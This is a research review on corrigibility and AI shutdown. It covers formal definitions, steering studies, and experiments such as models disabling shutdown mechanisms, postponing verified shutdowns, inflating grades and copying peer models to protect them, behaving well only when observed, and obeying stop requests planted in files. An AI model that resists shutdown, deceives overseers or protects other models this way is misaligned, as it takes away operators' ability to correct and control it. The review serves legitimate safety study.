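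People may not want an advanced system to stop immediately. Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* (2023) that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents could achieve nothing. Ideally, they think, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user. Being "off" in this sense is not just a physical state, because it depends on who the user is and what counts as a responsible handover. A system that does more therefore needs a concept of "off" that includes more about people.

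*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a physical description of an off-switch in a game between an AI assistant and a human. The state of the world includes a variable for whether the assistant is on or off, and once the assistant is off it stays off. The switch works if the assistant would end up off whenever it waited for the human and the human answered "off". A learner could arrive at this concept by studying machines if it already had the concept "off". But it couldn't tell from a photograph whether a switch works, because a disconnected button looks the same as a working one. The label, the wiring diagram and the last test result usually agree on whether a switch works, so that information is roughly redundant across them as long as technicians keep them accurate.

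This description leaves out what the switch is for. A hammer or a flood can also stop a server, but only the switch was installed to do so. The omission affects Nayebi's rule for protecting the switch. The rule compares the chance that the switch works after the assistant acts with the chance that it would have worked if the assistant had done nothing, and penalises a difference in either direction. It therefore penalises repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one, although operators who understood the switch's purpose would welcome the repair.

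Respecting shutdown is harder to observe. If an AI has stopped all hundred times its operators asked, either half of the record is enough to conclude that it generally stops when asked, so that habit is a reasonable candidate for a natural abstraction. But we can't tell from the record what the AI would do if it had something to lose by stopping and a way to avoid it, so an AI that respects shutdown could have the same record as one that has never had a chance to resist.

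### Conditions on shutdown behaviour

Most attempts to define respect for shutdown start from a list that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2015. In Nayebi's paraphrase, the AI should:

- shut down when people press the button;
- not stop them from pressing it;
- not press it itself, or cause anyone else to press it;
- make sure that any sub-agents or successors it builds also respect shutdown commands;
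- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Max Harms, who has written a long series of posts on corrigibility, explains the ban on seeking shutdown with the example of an AI that scores points for making paperclips. If someone presses its button, it instead scores 100 points for shutting down. The AI will encase the button in concrete if it can make trillions of paperclips, but will press the button itself if paperclips are hard to make.

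The same thing happens with almost any pair of values. Let U be the value an AI places on staying on and V the value it places on being shut down. If it can lower the probability of a button press from g to f, its expected gain from doing so is

(g − f) · (U − V)

With g = 0.5, f = 0.1, U = 10 and V = 0, the gain is 4. If V is larger than U, the AI gains by making a press more likely instead. The AI has a reason to interfere unless U and V are equal or interfering loses it more than it gains.

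Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more general results that don't assume the AI maximises expected value. Under some conditions that sound innocuous, an agent that prefers one of the two outcomes will try to bring it about, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. These theorems are about motives, not understanding. An AI could know exactly what its operators meant by "leave the button alone" and still interfere with it.

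*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a post that responds to the 2015 list, calls non-resistance to shutdown "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of how the world might end up can't straightforwardly capture it. A concept can be anti-natural in this sense and still be a natural abstraction, one that most learners would form.

The post also argues that non-resistance is the only essential item on the list. Building an uncontrollable successor would be a disaster, but so would starting a nuclear war, and a general preference for small, reversible changes could discourage an AI from doing either. A reader asked how a preference about physical outcomes could rule out manipulation, since nobody could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated someone in 2032. The author answered that low-impact actions would only have to prevent manipulation in the short term, while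 developers worked towards a fully aligned AI.

Treating successors as a separate problem may make the engineering easier, but the AI still needs a concept of a successor. The cluster's AI starts many scripts, and someone has to decide which ones must stop when the AI stops. Scripts are among the borderline cases where different systems' concepts of an agent are least likely to match.

### Shutdown instructability

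Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown covers successors, so a system has shut down only if its sub-agents have too. Their main example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. It might manipulate someone into continuing the conversation, or open a new chat window after being told to stop. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious.

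| Condition | What it requires | What it mentions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | If the human asked for shutdown, the system would be certain to shut down | Their request |
| Vigilance | The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better for them than continuing | Their request, knowledge and values |
| Caution | Shutting down would leave the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level | Their values |

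Obedience has the formula

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the system shuts down. The "do" means that we imagine setting the request by hand, so the condition covers requests that nobody would actually make. An AI that stopped whenever asked, but only because it had made sure that nobody would ask at an inconvenient time, could fail it.

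An AI that meets all three conditions leaves the human no worse off than neutral on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would be no worse than neutral. Without caution, the AI could make itself indispensable. For example, the cluster's AI could let the hospitals' backup systems decay and still be perfectly obedient, because its operators would no longer dare to switch it off.

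Obedience is the only condition that doesn't refer to what is good for people, but even obedience requires the concept of a request. A technician who leans on the button by accident hasn't requested a shutdown, and a physical description of the switch can't distinguish this from a deliberate press. Vigilance and caution require an account of the human's interests, which raises most of the same difficulties as defining harm, including the choice of a baseline. Carey and Everitt concede that if anyone could write down people's values in full, an AI could pursue them directly, and instructions would be much less useful. In practice, they suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human and penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

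The definition also leaves out the AI's intentions. Under the 2015 account, an AI must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers, whereas Carey and Everitt consider only its behaviour and the consequences. This makes their version easier to test, but it allows some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer and manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the combined effect was good for them.

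### Whether corrigibility has a simple core

Yudkowsky regards corrigibility as heavily reflective, so he would expect an AI's version of it to differ a lot from ours. He has also suggested that it might have a simple core, which would be the same for aliens trying to build a correctable AI. To find this core, an AI might imagine building another AI, knowing that it is itself prone to mistakes, and ask how it would want the other AI to behave. The two claims are compatible because a concept such as "whoever I answer to" can be both simple and reflective.

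Harms also thinks corrigibility has a simple core. On his account, a corrigible agent reliably acts so that its principal can freely fix flaws in how the agent is built, what it thinks and what it does. He thinks obedience follows from this but kindness does not. The definition is short, but it relies on the concepts "principal", "flaw" and "freely", and Harms acknowledges that what counts as the principal is an open question.

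Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, try to derive something like corrigibility without a principal. They begin with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who therefore won't care if the oven melts afterwards. But if this person first has to go out for cocoa powder, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a serious problem, because they still need the oven and eggs to bake the cake. Pursuing one goal as a step towards another therefore limits what you can damage along the way.

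They then imagine a restaurant chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a cake, the chef doesn't know what later customers will want, so he avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools. Other chefs are working too, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them. Almost every dish requires clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about the cake might take all of these, but this chef leaves them available and perhaps wipes down a counter for someone else.

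In both cases the limits come from the task and its surroundings. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if nearly all goals in the wider world depend on the same few resources, an AI could keep within these limits everywhere and have no final goal. It would keep out of other agents' way, behave predictably, and make it easy for people to find out what it was doing.

Wentworth later gave this as a reason to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. He agreed that Yudkowsky's way of pointing to the concept is extremely reflective, but argued that what an error-prone AI would do when building another AI is ordinary behaviour, which might have a less reflective description.

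The first of Harms's two objections to the restaurant argument was that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and he asked why the story had no owner. He expected an AI built on this plan to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, with no respect for agents that wanted something else. The reply was that the limits should be common to many different final goals, so they would forbid turning everything into batteries if that would interfere with most other plans.

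Harms liked this idea once he understood it, but objected that it still leaves out the principal. In his experience, fixed constraints are usually either brittle or crippling. A corrigible agent that is unsure whether an action is too drastic can stop and ask its principal, but an agent with only constraints has nobody to ask, so he guessed it would end up paralysed. Nobody in the discussion answered this directly.

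His objection seems right, at least for shutdown. A chef should stop baking if the order is cancelled, and Harms himself says that whatever sets a subgoal has to be able to abort it. But not everyone is entitled to cancel an order. If the owner of a rival restaurant tells the chef to stop, a general rule against getting in people's way doesn't settle whether the chef should obey. The restaurant argument gives a good reason to expect many capable systems to form a concept of not obstructing others, but it doesn't explain why they would defer to the particular people who are entitled to switch them off.

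Other readers doubted that the limits would protect the right things. Kitchen rules do very little to make the kitchen comfortable for cockroaches. One reader remembered a friend playing loud dance music in a forest at night because no people were nearby, although it probably disturbed the squirrels and pigeons. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation blocks every other chef's work to serve the larger goal. In wars and policing, the goal is often to stop someone else's plan. Another reader had repeatedly split personal goals into subgoals to see whether these looked like natural abstractions. They didn't, though the reader later thought this wasn't much evidence.

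### What researchers have measured inside models

There is very little research on how models represent shutdown. The usual method is steering, in which researchers find a direction associated with some trait, add it to a model's internal activity and see whether the answers change. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) covers several traits, including corrigibility and survival instinct. It describes a corrigible model as "always willing to be corrected or changed by your human user". For survival instinct, it contrasts a model that is happy to be turned off with one that wants to stay alive above all else. One test question for corrigibility asks whether the model would let people alter its priorities to make it more charismatic. A direction that changes such answers might represent deference to a principal or a general willingness to agree.

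Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred such directions from one model to another. A language model has an output vector for each word or word fragment it can produce. The team fitted a linear map between 100,000 of these vectors from each of two models, then used it to translate the directions. They tested seven traits in Llama 3 models, including corrigibility and survival instinct. In most cases, directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own directions did.

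This is some evidence of a shared representation, but all three models belong to one family, use the same vocabulary and probably learned from much of the same text. Lee and colleagues also found that steering directions often lie close to words related to the trait, such as "simpler" and "immediate" for short-sightedness. So part of what carried over between the models could be a way of talking about shutdown.

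No published study appears to compare shutdown concepts across model families. The nearest work covers other concepts or transfer in general. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that steering directions work across various language models after a linear translation, and that directions from small models can steer larger ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They used some directions to detect whether a concept was present and others to steer the model. Translated detectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detectors. Translated steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the detectors did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though most of these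 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

Even within a single model, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was almost never the best for steering. If shutdown is similar, two models could classify the same texts as describing a shutdown, while a direction that makes one more likely to stop has little effect on the other. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of steering varied a lot from one input to the next and depended more on the dataset than on the model. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made steering fail.

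The most direct study of shutdown is *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, September 2026), which tested a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on 192 scenarios. Half described a shutdown, either of the model itself or of another process, and the rest were controls. In the shutdown scenarios, the model chose between STOP, which accepted the shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running. The study presented each scenario twice, once with each order of the options.

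A classifier first used the model's internal activity to decide whether a scenario was about shutdown. If so, and if the model had answered KEEP, Davaripour tried up to five strengths of steering towards STOP and accepted the weakest that worked without disturbing the model too much.

| Type of scenario | Classified as shutdown | KEEP answers eligible for steering | Changed to STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
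| The model's own shutdown | 34 of 48 | 33 | 2 |
| Another process's shutdown | 38 of 48 | 51 | 0 |
| Controls | 8 of 96 | – | – |

The classifier was right about 160 of the 192 scenarios (83%), even though it had been trained on different kinds of scenarios. The model's activity therefore contains information about whether a text is about shutdown. But the classifier combined 50 measurements from three layers, including 18 scores for ideas such as "survival" and "stop". Its success doesn't show that the model has a simple representation of shutdown, or that it distinguishes a stopped machine from a request to stop.

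Steering hardly worked, succeeding in only two cases. In both, the model had already answered STOP when the options were in the other order, so steering mainly made its answers consistent. Davaripour also notes that the method had several attempts at each answer, so it would need to be compared with another method given the same number of attempts. The direction may therefore have contributed little even to the two successes.

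Steering also changed two answers in an earlier validation set, and all four changed answers were about the model's own shutdown, not another process's. If the changes had fallen at random among the eligible answers in each set, all four would have been about its own shutdown about 4% of the time. This is a slight hint that the model handles the two kinds of shutdown differently, as Yudkowsky's view of corrigibility would suggest. But four answers from one very small model are far too few to settle whether the concept is reflective.

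## Whether a concept the model has governs what it does

Davaripour could usually tell from a small model's internal activity whether a text was about shutdown, but could hardly ever steer the model into accepting shutdown. How a model responds to a stop command depends largely on what training rewarded. Training can only reward answers that a person or program scored highly, so it can't directly reward the use of a concept.

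Suppose engineers train the AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster to stop when its operators ask. They type stop commands at the console and reward the AI whenever it stops. The AI would earn full reward by following the rule "stop when an operator asks", but also by following the rule "stop when a command arrives at the console". It might understand what an operator is and still learn the second rule. Nobody would notice until an operator asked by telephone and the AI kept running.

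The problem gets worse if the scoring is consistently wrong. Suppose the scoring program accepts any valid signature, and 2% of the training commands come from contractors whose authority has ended but whose keys still work. An AI that obeys only its real operators loses marks on those commands, but one that obeys any valid signature doesn't. The chance that *n* independent training commands include none from these contractors is 0.98ⁿ, which is 13% for 100 commands and 0.004% for 500. More data therefore makes the wrong rule easier to learn. Random scoring errors wouldn't have this effect because no rule can predict them, which is why *Alignment By Default* bases its hope on noisy data.

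Wentworth expected most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would reveal that they differ from what people want. Developers might still find a good objective by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to behave well, but this process would not detect a system that was deceiving them.

Training can also change behaviour that the data doesn't seem to be about. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for small sets of ordinary-looking examples with unexpected effects. They trained a small model on each set of about 150 prompts and answers, then tested it for one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 sets that made a behaviour more common, and many had the same effect on other models. Machine learning researchers who read examples from 64 sets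 predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues were looking for such sets, so the total doesn't measure how often ordinary data has these effects. But the findings do mean that engineers could train the cluster's AI carefully on shutdown, then weaken the effect of that training with a batch of examples about something else.

### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

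Comparing copies of a model from before and after it learned a behavior can help show whether the behavior uses a concept the model already had. The research institute Ai2 publishes such copies of its OLMo-3 model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 25 of them, from early pretraining to the finished chat model.

The study first looked for a representation of moral content. It compared the model's activity on sentences with a moral element, such as a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, with its activity on similar neutral sentences, such as the woman counting her change. Three collections of text gave three directions, which together form what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace. After 1,000 training steps, the subspace already had a similarity of 0.869 to its form at the end of pretraining, where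 1 means identical, and this rose to 0.999. The first stage of fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. Later stages hardly moved the subspace.

This seems to be good evidence that the representation comes from pretraining and survives safety training. Reblitz-Richardson calls it "moral comprehension", which may be too strong. A simple classifier picked out the moral content with 100% accuracy in every copy, even the earliest, so the test was probably easy.

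The model's decision to refuse a request, by contrast, formed mostly during fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction, measured just before the answer begins, that separates requests the finished model refuses from those it accepts. The pretrained model has a forerunner of this direction, but the similarity between the two is only 0.155. Unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.070, so the forerunner is real but weak. It stabilized late in pretraining without moving closer to the later refusal direction.

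Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the 0.999 covers only pretraining. The fairer comparison is with 0.757, which also includes the effect of fine-tuning, and that gap is still large.

The main experiment tested what the model's decision to refuse depends on. It used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as requests for help with embezzling an employer's money and with managing the same money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two requests in a pair, then measured how far this shifted the model's moral judgement and its decision about refusing. The table gives each shift as a share of the shift from a full swap.

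| Directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 5% | 3% |
| 3 moral directions | 46% | 27% |
| 8 moral directions | 59% | 22% |
| 16 moral directions | 66% | 24% |
| The harm direction alone | – | 33% |

Adding more moral directions kept changing how OLMo-3 judged requests, but after the first three it made no further difference to refusal. The single direction for harm affected refusal at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends mainly on a harm signal and does not depend on most of the moral content the model uses to judge the same requests.

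The evidence is suggestive but weaker than that conclusion implies. The harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, so much of what drives refusal remains unidentified. The levelling-off appeared in both the original 23 pairs and 19 new ones, but the 95% interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no gap.

OLMo-3 is also the only model that went through the full causal test. In a check on Llama-3.1 at one layer, swapping moral directions produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone produced 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusal therefore seems to use broad moral content. Qwen2.5 fell in between but had too few pairs to classify. In GPT-OSS, refusal resembled the harm direction, but this evidence is only correlational.

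Carlsmith argued that concepts a model has before its later training are more likely to structure its motives. OLMo-3 had the moral subspace before that training, yet its refusals depended little on it. Llama fits his argument better. A modest safety goal concerns harm, not morality in general, so a refusal decision that depended on harm alone might be what a developer wanted. This assumes that the signal represents harm. Like the harm directions researchers compared across languages, it comes from requests that people labelled as harmful, so it could represent a category of forbidden requests instead.

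Chance differences between pretraining runs also affect refusal. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models' refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between copies of one pretraining run but at only 0.81 between separate runs on the same data.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment on shutdown is "Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs", by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how they gave thirteen models mathematics problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88%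 and 95% of the time.

An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that these models behaved as they did because the user had given them two conflicting instructions without ranking them, though the more obvious explanation is that they want to survive. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

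| What the model was facing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown warning in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown request after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure makes Gemini look worse than it was, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. With the clear statement, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run. In 89% of Gemini's failures after advance notice, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

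One commenter thought the team had drawn the wrong conclusion. Theorists have long expected capable systems to avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, and the commenter saw a model that avoids shutdown to finish some mathematics as an example of this. On this view, a model given a clear instruction still has the same reasoning, but the instruction outweighs it. A member of the team replied that protecting one assigned task is different from having a general tendency to stay on, and that these runs don't show such a tendency.

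Neither explanation suggests that the models lacked the concept of shutdown. A model can't try to save its answers before a shutdown unless it has some idea of what the shutdown will do.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake, the study used a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer much about catastrophes. Still, the effect of an instruction can be hard to predict. Schlatter and colleagues also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over anything the user types. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), this made most models more likely to resist. The paper concludes that even a firm instruction is only one of the influences on what a model does.

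### Newer models and the person asking

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They took recorded sessions in which AI agents worked on software, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in sessions with real developers.

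Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without a signature check. In some, they planted a stop request in a file or database that the agent was reading, where obeying it would be a mistake. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
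| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the ordinary requests to stop but almost never obeyed a planted one. With the check, it stopped every time, so it apparently had trouble telling who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and stopped for nearly anyone. Both models failed to identify the principal, and a signature helped because they couldn't work out from the text of a request who had sent it.

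Some failures to stop occur even when the model knows who its principal is. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures to stop, or about 0.9% of all responses, came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that it was genuine. In one of the coding tests, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". An operator might forgive this delay, but the model clearly understood the request, knew it was authorised, and put something else first.

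The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the tests cover only what a model does after a request arrives. A model that persuaded its operators never to make a request would get a perfect score. The models may also have recognised the tests. When other AI systems estimated how likely each transcript was to be from an evaluation, their average was 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from genuine use.

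### Protecting colleagues

In "Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models", Potter and colleagues studied what models do when another AI faces shutdown. Kahn (2026) describes the study in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model at a fictional company had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained that model, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told it to prevent the shutdown, but all seven models tested sometimes did, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful".

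Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation here, because the prompts didn't emphasize completing a task. Potter and colleagues suggest that the models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, applying a concept of harm too broadly after safety training, or acting on a real motive to preserve others. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know which explanation is right.

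A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the basic finding but not all of the numbers. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again. The replication also tested a version in which the AI colleague was replaced with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Across four models, the rates of misconduct did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. This gives no sign that the models protect other AI systems more than they protect people, though with 50 runs per condition the test could have missed a modest difference.

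This fits the explanation about harm quite well. Someone who loses a job is usually worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account the models were right that a low grade would harm the employee. It is much less clear whether shutdown harms an AI, and people would disagree about it. A model that counts shutdown as harm may have a recognisable concept of harm that covers a case its developers didn't choose to include. For such a model, the two halves of the instruction "do not harm anyone, and allow shutdown" can conflict. A more precise concept of harm would not resolve the conflict, because someone would still have to decide which half takes priority.

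To look for signs that the models knew they were breaking their instructions, the replication also had another language model read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in the runs where it misbehaved. In 99% of them, Kimi had noted the conflict and given a reason for going ahead. The replication also tested OLMo-3 after each of three stages of fine-tuning. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct stayed about the same (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), but the mix changed. Copying the other model to safety fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Further training seems to have changed the form of this small model's misconduct more than its frequency.

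### Missing concepts and unheeded ones

In most of these experiments, the models seem to have had the concept of shutdown but not acted on it. They planned around the shutdown, gave reasons for delaying it, and usually complied once someone told them clearly that shutdown took priority. The concept of a principal is different, because several models couldn't tell an operator's request from a planted one. Some models may have applied the concept of harm more widely than their developers intended.

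This reading relies heavily on what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. In Biyani and colleagues' first set of coding tasks, the models gave no reason for 52% of their failures to stop. Some of those models may have continued without recognising the request as a request.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by looking inside an open model. They would find the internal activity that distinguishes an authorised stop request from other messages, then compare runs where the model stopped with runs where it carried on. If that activity were missing when the model carried on, training it to recognise requests better might be enough. If the activity were equally strong in both, the model would have recognised the request and done something else, and a better concept of shutdown would not help.

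## Whether concepts last as a model learns more

Looking inside a model can show whether it recognises a stop request today. But the AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster will keep learning, and its goals will have to keep their meaning through each ontological shift, when the concepts it uses to describe the world change. In 2011 de Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal from an old world model into a new one.

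### A corridor that turns out to be longer

The method works on models with a fixed list of possible states. For each state, the model gives the probability of each thing the agent might see there and of each state that might follow each action. When the agent adopts a new model, its actions and senses stay the same and only the list of states changes.

De Blanc's program then fills in two tables. One gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one, and the other translates in the opposite direction. Good tables let either model stand in for the other. You should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the answer back, and get nearly what the new model predicts by itself. The program adjusts the tables to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, as small as it can. The value of a new state s is then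 the average value of the old states t that it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

where φ(t | s) is the probability in the first table.

In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the translation the program found, rounded, and the value of each new square. The last column adds a goal that de Blanc did not consider, standing on the second square from the left.

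| New square | Corresponds to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old square 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Old square 2 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old square 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Old square 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same because the agent can see the right end and so can match it exactly. The other goal gives half value to the middle square, which resembles the old second and third squares equally. That figure comes only from the symmetry of the corridor, since nothing in either model makes standing there half as good.

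Something similar could happen with authority. Suppose the cluster's new model contains a kind of process that behaves half like an old "operator" and half like an old "script". The method would assign obeying it half the value of obeying an operator, though the hospitals would want the AI to obey it either fully or not at all. The method also matches states only by how they look and what follows from them. If a dismissed contractor and a current one type the same commands with the same results, the method can't distinguish which is a principal.

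De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. It is also too slow for large models, since even thirty machines that can each be on or off have more than a billion joint states. He considered stating the goal in terms of what the agent observes, which would avoid translation. But observations are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent might manipulate its observations.

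### Temperature and phlogiston

De Blanc also gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by how the region's atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, that definition no longer applies. Physicists made the same switch and kept the concept of temperature. Different kinds of thermometer still agreed, so physicists had to explain why using the new theory, and their explanation redefined temperature in quantum terms. This is roughly what we would expect from the natural latent theorem.

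Even so, the finer theory led to the surprising result that some magnetic systems have a temperature below absolute zero. These systems are hotter than anything with a positive temperature, because heat flows out of them into any ordinary object. An AI told to keep a sample below 20 degrees could satisfy the instruction by putting it in such a state.

Phlogiston fared much worse. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things released this substance into the air when they burned, which explained why a candle in a sealed jar soon goes out. But metals gain weight when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning takes in oxygen. Modern chemistry has no equivalent of phlogiston, so a goal of producing as much of it as possible would have no clear translation. But a goal of keeping the air in a hospital ward free of phlogiston could be translated quite well as keeping enough oxygen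 in it, because the chemists were right that burning and breathing spoil air in the same way.

"Human" and "off" resemble temperature, since many independent signs agree on whether something is human or off. "Stopped for good" is closer to phlogiston, because it depends on there being a single thing that either runs or doesn't, which is false once copies can resume elsewhere. Harm is partly like temperature, because injuries have many clear signs, but no finer theory of the world will supply the baseline against which harm is measured. The history of science is a poor guide to "principal", because a court or a board can change who has authority without any new discovery.

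### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Both of those shifts are limited evidence about machines, because people made them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in copies of its network saved during a million steps of training.

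They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player is in check. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for scoring things like king safety. For each concept, they tested whether a linear formula could recover its value from the network's internal activity.

Many concepts became readable quite suddenly after about 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's piece values were close to those in chess books. In the study's 2021 preprint, from 64,000 steps onwards, a formula using activity from halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run gave similar results. So in chess, at least, a system can form many human concepts without human records. AlphaZero did have some human help,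 since people invented the rules and its input listed each type of piece separately.

Some of these concepts later became harder to recover from AlphaZero's activity. As AlphaZero grew stronger, for example, its activity matched Stockfish's score for threats more closely at first and then less closely. But the formulas could still accurately recover specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Stockfish's score combines facts like this with its programmers' judgement of how much each threat matters, so AlphaZero may have kept representing the facts but stopped weighing them as the programmers did. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that the formulas may have missed information spread widely across the network. If the first explanation is right, the concept of harm may be at similar risk, because it also combines facts, such as injuries, with a judgement of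 how much they matter.

Separate training runs differed more in their choice of moves than in their concepts. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and two gave the other about 90%.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested a different chess network for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Classifiers could detect these concepts with 80 to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but usually with only 50 to 65% accuracy by layer 15 of 18. This compares layers of one finished network, not stages of learning, so it doesn't justify the paper's inference that systems become more alien as they get better at chess. Late layers produce the move, which may no longer require a concept that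 earlier layers have already used.

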